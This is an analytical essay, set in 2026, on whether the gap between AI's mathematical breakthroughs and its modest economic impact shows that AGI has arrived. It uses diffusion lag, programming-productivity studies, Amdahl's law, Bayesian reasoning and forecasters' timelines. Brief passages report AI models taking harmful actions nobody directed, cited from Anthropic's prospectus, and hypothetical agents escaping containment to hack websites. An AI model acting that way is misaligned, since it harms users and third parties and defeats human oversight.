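A rough calculation shows how much the supply might matter. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents cost several million dollars to run and worked at most 880,000 agent-hours. If the total was $5 million, each agent-hour cost at least about $6. At $10 an hour, the $70.7 billion would buy about 7 billion agent-hours, roughly what 3.5 million people work in a year. If customers paid $100,000 for the equivalent of one person's working year, Anthropic would earn $350 billion a year, about five times its current annualised revenue but well short of trillions.

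The estimate depends on how much work an agent does in an hour. Agents can finish hours' worth of coding in minutes, and if they did ten hours of human work in one hour, the same computing could bring in $3.5 trillion. But Anthropic needs much of its computing to train new models. A limited supply of computing could explain why no AI company earns trillions, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic earns $68 billion when the more cautious estimate is $350 billion.

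### Law, liability and trust

The law can also prevent a capable AI system from doing a job. In many countries only a licensed person may prescribe a drug or sign an audit, and if an AI's advice harms a client, it may be unclear who is liable. However, a licensed accountant can sign work that a hundred agents prepared, and much knowledge work needs no licence. To explain a factor of 590 by itself, the law would have to keep AI out of more than 99% of the work.

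Trust is a more serious obstacle. The first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus, which Mint quotes, is that its models have taken harmful actions "that no user or third party directed". A firm that reads this might refuse to give even a brilliant model access to its payroll. Unlike a flaw in one employee, a flaw in a model affects every copy, so the sameness that Patel counts as an advantage in hiring is also a danger.

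If distrust keeps sales down, low revenue is poor evidence about intelligence. Patel could reply that employers pay partly for reliability. That is fair under his definition, since a job isn't completely automated if someone still has to watch the machine. The reply is less convincing under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because trustworthiness isn't one of their ten mental abilities.

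### Restricted release

Customers can't always buy the strongest models, and the models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were not on sale when the proofs appeared. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November as variants of the same model, but Observer reports that only vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can get Mythos. On the day of the stock-market listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, according to Hindustan Times.

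The revenue and the mathematical results come from different models, which matters when comparing them. A model that is not for sale earns no revenue, regardless of how intelligent it is.

But delays of a few months can't explain most of the gap for the models already on sale. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 in its fastest quarter. If a better model had come out six months earlier and brought forward two quarters of growth at that rate, revenue would be about six times higher, which would still leave a gap of about a factor of 100. Restricted release would matter more if the unreleased models were so much better that they could do whole jobs that current ones can't. Outsiders can't test that until they can use those models.

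### Diffusion lag and the electric motor

Economists often answer arguments like Patel's with the history of electric power, which Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not supply more than half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. David linked roughly half of the speedup to the spread of electric motors.

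The delay came largely from how factories worked. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners put their machines where the shaft could reach them, often in buildings several storeys high. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one or a few large electric motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the work went on in much the same way.

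The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then stop one machine without stopping the others, and arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory. They could also put everything on one floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to carry the shafts. But the new layout required new buildings, and owners had little reason to abandon old ones that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, and electricity had to become cheaper.

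OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so on David's timetable 2026 corresponds to 1886, when factory output would have been a useless guide to the value of electricity. Many firms may now be using AI the way early factories used the single large motor. For example, a report that a model drafts in an hour may still wait a week for a manager's approval. The blogger daveshap (2025), replying to Patel, similarly complains that the industry fixates on "Day 0" capabilities, meaning models' raw intelligence and benchmark scores, and misunderstands where AI is in the technology cycle.

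### Could AI install itself?

The comparison with electric motors is weaker for a technology that can do knowledge work, because a motor could not design a factory, retrain the staff or persuade the owner to rebuild. An AI equal to human consultants, engineers and trainers could study how a firm operates, plan a better arrangement, write the software and teach people to use it. Its copies could then use that experience at the next firm. If people have to spend years fitting an AI into their companies, that is some evidence that the AI lacks abilities that good employees have.

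Some causes of delay would remain. Law firms and banks already have computers and don't need to rebuild their offices, but data centres and power stations still take years to build. An AI also can't reorganise a firm without permission, which managers may be slow to give. Byrnes's immigrants face similar limits. A talented engineer from abroad can start quickly because there is a vacancy designed for a person, but doesn't usually restructure the department. Foreign doctors often spend years requalifying before they can practise. Byrnes is right that a capable newcomer can be useful almost immediately, but this doesn't show that millions of newcomers could take over most jobs at once.

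Customers' behaviour gives some idea of how long the lag is. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Firms that had begun to use AI could evidently expand its use quickly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third quarter partly to disappointing versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. If he is right, spending responds to the quality of models within months, which fits Patel's explanation better than a lag of decades. But these customers had already adopted AI, and firms that have barely started may be much slower.

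The gain also depends on the software around a model. Futurum Group names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among the main causes of the company's growth in early 2026. Programmers couldn't get the full benefit of the model until someone built that software, and other professions may still be waiting for an equivalent. This delay is short compared with that of electrification, and it should shrink as models get better at writing software.

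Anthropic's own workforce is probably the best test, because the usual obstacles to adoption are smallest there. The staff know the models well, have access to unreleased versions and can redesign their work around them. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, yet headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to about 5,300. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million over the same period, so the company would have needed far more people to earn the same revenue at the old rate. Reluctance to dismiss staff can't explain the growth in headcount, because it came from new hires. If Anthropic had a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, it would have had little reason to recruit so many people.

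## Programming output, employment and productivity statistics

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, yet the company keeps hiring, so writing code must be only part of its staff's work. Programming is a good field for studying how much the other parts matter, because programmers adopted AI earlier than people in most other professions and their tools record nearly every change they make.

### What happens when programmers use AI

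Early trials gave conflicting results on whether AI helps programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments in which companies gave a randomly chosen group of developers an assistant that suggested code completions. Among 4,867 developers, those who used it finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in a trial in early 2025 (METR, 2026). Experienced developers listed tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time.

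That slowdown, which people still cite, was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If AI halves the time for five tasks and doesn't change it for another five, a developer who submits only the second five will seem to gain nothing from AI.

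Better evidence about newer tools comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

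Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

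The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a numerical target. The extra code strained the review process, as each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger proportion of changes than before, though that is a crude measure of quality. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged everyone to use them.

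### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output closer to what customers buy than pull requests are, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are their estimates of the combined effect of three kinds of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

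| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time to spend on apps, so flat usage is weak evidence about the AI's ability. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

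Epoch AI points out that estimates of time saved can also overstate the gain in productivity when people use AI to write code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. For example, a programmer might use AI to build a tool in an hour that would otherwise have taken 20 hours, but nobody would have paid for 20 hours of work on it.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, is more optimistic about the value of the extra code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the total output of a researcher at the company. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. That is doubtful, because lines of code on GitHub grew much faster than releases did. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

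### Why speeding up one part has a limited effect

Suppose AI makes a share s of a job k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one day, the faster part now takes s/k of a day and the rest still takes 1 − s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The time taken by the other parts of a job limits the gain from speeding up one part, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a programmer spends 30% of the day writing code and AI makes that ten times faster, a day's work takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of a day, a speed-up of only 1.37 times. Even if the code appeared instantly, the speed-up would be 1.43 times, because meetings, testing and review would take as long as before.

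| Share of the job accelerated | Overall speed-up if that part is ten times faster | If that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

The formula assumes that the programmer can spend the saved time on the rest of the job. Often someone else does the next step and has no more time than before. Demirer and colleagues model this situation and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. In a simplified version with one AI stage, one human stage and equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

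output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

We should therefore expect only a small overall gain from a system that is superb at part of a job, so a 30% rise in releases doesn't show that AI is bad at programming. A system that could do the whole job would not face this limit, because it would not have to wait for a slow human stage. The programming studies are good evidence that AI was not doing whole jobs in early 2026.

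These findings are weaker evidence that AI couldn't have done more, because a company may keep people in the process out of caution or habit. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI took over much of the reviewing within months, and the share of changes that developers undid didn't rise. Some of the human work that looked necessary may not have been. Both studies also predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much of the job the newest models could take on.

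### Adoption and young workers

Programming is a small part of the economy. If it accounted for 3% of total output and AI let programmers produce 30% more, total output would rise by about 0.9%, probably spread over several years. That would be hard to find in national statistics, so a visible effect would require gains in many other occupations.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, reports that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Surveys that count any use give much higher figures. Dir.bg's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a partly promotional Bulgarian article, cites a Gallup survey in which 52% of American employees used AI at work in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023. It also cites a survey of nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, in which 78% of firms used AI. The executives thought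 AI had added only about 0.2% a year to productivity growth over three years and had hardly changed employment. Wide adoption is compatible with a small effect, because someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email a month and a programmer who runs agents all day may both count as users.

The calm labour market could also hide losses in a small group. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a Stanford preprint from November 2025, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release. If these workers held 2% of all jobs, a fall of that size would remove about 0.3% of jobs, too few to stand out in the national total.

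Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so young programmers might have struggled even without AI. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but they think most of the change is still to come.

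If AI is the cause, it makes sense that young workers would be affected first, because junior jobs contain more of the clearly defined work that models do best, and a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. This would show that models are useful, but not that they can match the experienced staff who still have their jobs.

### Productivity growth

US labour productivity, the output from each hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, and growth over the full year was 2.1%. Since late 2019 productivity has risen by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. After almost seven years, output per hour is nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

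That 5% is hard to attribute to AI, because the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT and the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement has older causes. Tawil mentions other economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, who argue that AI has begun to affect the statistics.

An effect as small as the one the executives reported would be very hard to confirm. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate of annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, partly because it had overestimated hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision is as large as the whole gain the executives attributed to AI.

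Productivity has grown much faster in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, than in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) puts growth in output per worker there at 13.7% in the year to the second quarter, against 2.17% for the whole economy. The sector has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so its latest growth is about six percentage points above average. If the sector produces 5% of national output, those six points add roughly 0.3 points to national growth.

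Even that gain could come from new data centres, which raise the sector's output per worker because they produce a lot with few staff, rather than from people working faster with AI. AI's clearest effects on the economy so far come from this construction. Carollo and colleagues report that demand for chips and other equipment has raised some prices enough to push up overall inflation.

### Acemoglu's estimate

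The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu had predicted that the effect would be small. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he used a rule closely related to the bottleneck formula:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu estimated that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by a little over 14% on average, for a total gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He then lowered the estimate because he expected the remaining tasks to be harder for AI than the ones researchers had tested.

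Critics tend to accept the multiplication but dispute the numbers. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots, so neither reflects what an agent that can work for hours could do. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same framework and got a median of about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, where a machine that can prove famous theorems might matter most.

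The executives' estimate of 0.2% a year is about three times what Acemoglu expected, although theirs is only an opinion. We can't use his estimate to judge whether AGI exists, because he assumed that AI would affect few tasks and save little on each. If AI could do half of all tasks and save 60% of their cost, the same multiplication would give a 30% cut in the economy's costs.

### Noah Smith's claim that AGI has arrived

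In July 2026, soon after the Jacobian counterexample, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", but he thinks it has barely changed the world. People still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay, and he describes productivity growth as decent but not amazing. He discusses several explanations for how AGI could be here and have changed so little.

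The writer Ruxandra Teslo points to bottlenecks such as governance as a source of friction. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, three in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval. If the laboratory work became ten times faster, the total would fall only to 7.3 years, because trials and approval would still take seven. Even a generally intelligent AI would have to wait five years to observe a drug's five-year effects.

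If friction is the main cause, the gains should be larger where organisations can change easily and grow as people adapt. The study by He and colleagues fits this fairly well. AI raised output by about 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, and developers gained more the longer they had used it. But the gain on GitHub still shrank between commits and releases, even though most software is barely regulated. People probably still do some stages because models can't yet do them well enough, as Epoch found when it tried to give models its own office work.

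Smith expects AI itself to remove some of the friction. Nobody at the German company Zeiss can fully explain how it makes such precise mirrors for chipmaking machines, because the knowledge is spread among its employees in many small techniques. Smith suggests that firms could record how their staff work and have AI look for improvements, so that other companies could catch up faster. This is a forecast, and it relies more on AI's capacity to process data than on its intelligence.

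**Diminishing returns to intelligence.** François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence emphasises efficient learning, suggests that intelligence has an upper limit. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing changes little. He thinks clever people are close to the limit but have not reached it, and that they can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, by using tools. Smith had suggested something similar, imagining that Terence Tao would seem superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when choosing a place for lunch.

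Diminishing returns are a good argument against expecting a sudden explosion of technology, and they could explain why AI has not produced inventions beyond human imagination. They don't explain why ordinary work has changed so little, because AI would only have to match existing employees to change that. Ten million extra analysts would transform many industries even if none was cleverer than the analysts already there. Smith himself points out that companies can increase the supply of AI by building data centres, while the number of people depends on birth rates.

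Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits performance at many real-world tasks and that people are already close to the limit. Suppose no forecaster, however intelligent, could call a certain kind of election correctly more than 75% of the time. If trained people manage 73%, even a perfect AI could beat them by only two percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Tawil groups them with Acemoglu among those who expect gradual change.

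Smith answers that the world may contain regularities that AI could use even though they are too complicated for people to understand. He calls them "cloud laws" and gives language as an example, since models learned to write like people although researchers never found simple rules for how people write. Forecasting contests could show who is right about elections.

But chance can't explain failures at tasks that people complete. Freelancers completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, and the best model still failed on more than half of them in November. On those projects, the freelancers had some skill or knowledge that the model lacked.

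That points to a simpler explanation, that models beat most people at many tasks but still can't do most jobs from start to finish. Smith accepts part of this, calling AI's abilities "spiky", but says that people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them. His claim about AGI is defensible if the term means being better than most people at a wide range of mental tasks, but much harder to defend if it means being able to do most jobs, because the few things people still do better can keep AI from completing a job.

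## Combining the mathematical and the economic evidence

Proof of a famous theorem and a lack of major economic change can both be evidence about the same claim, and Bayes' rule can combine them. The calculation below is an illustration that uses invented probabilities to find out which of them matter most.

Let G be the claim that a particular AI system could do 95% of remote jobs, those that people do entirely at a computer. Suppose someone gives G a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. They think the system would prove a famous theorem with probability 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if G is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a proof raises the probability of G to 25% (odds of 3 to 9).

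The system then goes on sale, and a year later its effect on the economy is still small. If G is false, that is what one would expect, with a probability of, say, 0.95. If G is true, it depends on the diffusion lag:

- If lags are long, a small effect after one year might have probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and G falls to about 15%.
- If lags are short, it might have probability 0.05. The ratio is about 0.053, and G falls to about 2%.

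The assumed lag determines whether the two pieces of evidence together favour G or count against it, so two people who agree about the theorem, the statistics and the starting probability could still finish with one above 10% and the other well below it. The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 50% would finish at 61% with long lags and 14% with short ones.

The next table continues the calculation, assuming that each further quiet year has the same probability as the first. The middle column is for someone who thinks long and short lags are equally likely.

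| Quiet years since release | Long lag | Lag unknown | Short lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | Under 0.01% |

After two quiet years, even someone who believes in long lags gives G a probability below the original 10%. The person in the middle column also learns about lags. After one quiet year, they should think that, if G is true, there is a 91% chance the lag is long, so the second quiet year lowers their odds on G by less than the first did.

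If the lag were as long as the electric motor's, there would be little economic effect in the first few years almost regardless of what the technology could do. G would therefore stay near 25% until around the time the effect was due. Anyone who attributes the lack of an effect to a long lag should therefore give a rough estimate of its length.

One forecast that readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have debated gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and separately estimates how long AI would then take to do half of those jobs. A commenter combined the two estimates and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI replaces half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. That implies only a 1 in 4 chance of replacement by that date even if AGI arrives by 2027.

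### Many theorems from one model

We should not multiply the odds by 3 for every new theorem, because theorems from the same model are not independent evidence. OpenAI's October release contained 372 sets of related results, which came from one model that mostly worked from a single prompt, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 3³⁷², a number with 178 digits.

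Suppose that only systems superb at mathematics prove famous theorems, and that each has a 0.9 probability of proving any given one. Suppose also that every system for which G is true is superb at mathematics, as are a third of the others. The probability of one proof is then 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if it is false, as before. The probability of two proofs is 0.81 if G is true and 0.27 if it is false, so the ratio is still 3. After ten proofs, the probability of G would still be 25%, whereas ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise it above 99.9%.

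A second company's proof adds some evidence, because it makes it less likely that the first company's success was a fluke. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP differ. But both companies' models may have succeeded because they practised on problems with checkable answers, in which case the second proof is still little evidence of how well they do other work.

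A success in another field would add more. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. If physicists came to accept it, the paper would be useful evidence of breadth, because Lean can't check whether a theory describes nature. For now, VentureBeat describes it as unverified and contested.

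The economic measures are also not independent of each other. Unemployment claims, productivity and AI companies' revenue all depend on how much work firms give to AI. If firms are slow to adopt it, all three will look unimpressive, and counting them as three separate objections to G would exaggerate the case against G.

### Direct tests

Theorems and sales figures are both useful for judging G because they are clues to how well a system would do remote work. Both matter less once somebody has watched the system try the work. If a company could test a model on a fair sample of all remote jobs, the theorem would add nothing, and a lack of economic effects would mostly be evidence about the lag between capability and economic impact.

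No existing test is that good, but even a rough one can outweigh the theorem. The best model passed 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in November. Suppose a score that low has probability 0.05 if G is true of that model and 0.9 if it is false. The probability of G then falls from 25% to about 2%, without any assumption about lags. Someone who thinks the projects are unrepresentative, because so many involve visual or audio work, might use 0.2 instead of 0.05 and get 7%.

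Some evidence also comes from inside AI companies, where adoption should be fastest. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about four hours with an 80% success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with data on the work that AI companies' own staff give to their models. On that work, models reach an 80% success rate only for tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

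Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster at the same task. But Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are now 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, so specialists' speed can't explain the whole difference. Reluctant managers can't explain it either, because the staff had already handed over the tasks. But an 80% success rate is a strict standard for work that is easy to retry, and a model can be very useful without meeting it.

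### Economic data describe older models

A small economic effect is evidence only about models that customers can buy. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, which included test scores for three models better than any the public had seen. If G is about one of those models, a small economic effect is equally likely whether G is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%.

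Delayed release explained little of the gap in revenue, but it could matter more for test scores, which can rise quickly. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index kept doubling every three months, a model three months ahead of public models would pass more than 80% of the projects.

Customers might also see only a small part of what even a released model can do with enough computing. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x" more computing than the public does. The figure is loose, but OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes is an example of what he means. However, an ability that costs millions of dollars to use would not replace many office workers.

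### Changing the test after a system passes it

Many people who once said they would take a machine seriously only if it did original mathematics now ask for something else. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". People deny that AI will do something, claim once it does that nobody ever doubted it, and then name a new feat that would change their minds.

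He wrote this a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that people should be alarmed if AI agents escaped from containment and conspired to hack websites, and AIs then solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium problems. He asks whether the news of September 2026 would have looked to him in 2006 like the beginning of the singularity, a period of runaway AI progress. He says it would have, so he thinks he has to accept that conclusion now.

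This rule promotes honesty by making people admit what they used to believe, but it is less reliable as a guide to the truth. If Hofstadter had heard in 1979 about Deep Blue's victory, he would have concluded that a generally intelligent machine had arrived. He was wrong about what chess required, and he was right to change his mind. Aaronson's warnings were about danger and the pace of progress, not office jobs. He says that the singularity is "wildly unevenly distributed" and that he still unloads the dishwasher. One can agree with him and still give G a low probability.

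Patel argues that it is sometimes reasonable to change the tests for general intelligence. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models have since acquired the abilities he thought would be sufficient, such as reasoning and learning from a few examples, but they still haven't automated that much work. He concludes that there is more to intelligence and labour than he had realised.

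We can use the illustrative calculation to judge between them. Before the theorem, the person who gives G a 10% probability expects a proof with a probability of 36% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3). A proof would raise the probability of G to 25%, and the absence of one would lower it to 1.6%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to the original 10%. In Bayesian reasoning this average always equals the starting probability, so a success must count in favor of any claim that a failure would count against.

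A critic who spent years citing AI's inability to do research mathematics as evidence against general intelligence can't now call that ability irrelevant without revising their earlier argument. If they decide that the test was weaker than they thought, then the earlier failures were weaker evidence too, and they should have been less confident all along. The same applies to an enthusiast who predicted mass layoffs within a year of AGI and, after a year without them, says that economic effects take longer to appear.

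Revising a test is justified when other evidence shows that a system can pass it without having the ability in question. Patel has some evidence of this kind, because models that reason very well still fail at ordinary office work. He also keeps the goal fixed, at 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and changes his mind about what it takes to reach it. His appeal to revenue is weaker. If adoption is slow, an explanation he dismisses as "cope", low revenue doesn't show that his old test was too easy.

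Patel's view is falsifiable, because he says AGI would generate trillions of dollars in revenue and automate nearly all knowledge work. But he also expects to be saying in 2030 that models have made a lot of progress and still lack "X, Y, and Z". Someone who revises every intermediate test in this way will recognise AGI only after it has transformed the economy, too late to prepare for it. It is better to write down the next test in advance, and how much passing it would change one's mind, as Christiano did for the Olympiad.

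Doing so also helps to tell whether someone whose views didn't change after a result was stubborn or had expected it. Jacob Tsimerman, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in July, complained in September that people had not learned what they should have about AI's capabilities from the Navier–Stokes result, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. That is a fair criticism of people who had thought such a result impossible, but someone who had long expected it had less to learn. In December 2024 Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already, because the news would come sooner or later. When such news did come, thezvi writes, he hardly changed his views, because earlier results in mathematics had already changed them.

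### What forecasters did

The Riemann proof surprised most forecasters. According to thezvi, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement, although some of them had probably not updated old forecasts. Within a week of the proof, the chance implied by a betting market that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. thezvi thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

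Those forecasts are about mathematics. The forecast dates for general AI also moved earlier in the autumn of 2026, but by less and mostly for other reasons.

**Shane Legg**, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has predicted for years that there is a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people perform. "Full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, would also cover exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories. Eight days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he was still "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

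Legg changed his forecast on 25 November, to 65% according to Inc. Russia, which links the change to that month's run of scientific results. Going from 50% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If the report is right, everything Legg learned between mid-September and late November changed his odds less than a single theorem does in the illustrative calculation. His scale also suggests why a theorem might not change his forecast much. He expects machines to manage ordinary tasks before exceptional ones, but in mathematics the exceptional achievement came first, so it is a poor guide to how close machines are to managing the ordinary tasks.

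Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI could be two or three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May, and attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason not to read too much into each change in his forecast.

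The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the largest change to its forecasts, which concern milestones in automating AI research and, later, other work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

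*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed its forecast dates only slightly, but added AI companies' revenue to predict when programming will be automated. Patel uses revenue to argue that AGI hasn't arrived, while the update uses it to estimate when AGI might arrive. These uses are compatible because revenue can be growing very fast and still be far too low for AGI to have arrived.

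On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters also gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to G, will arrive before 2028.

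Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. The Riemann proof came out ten days later, so it can't have influenced them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

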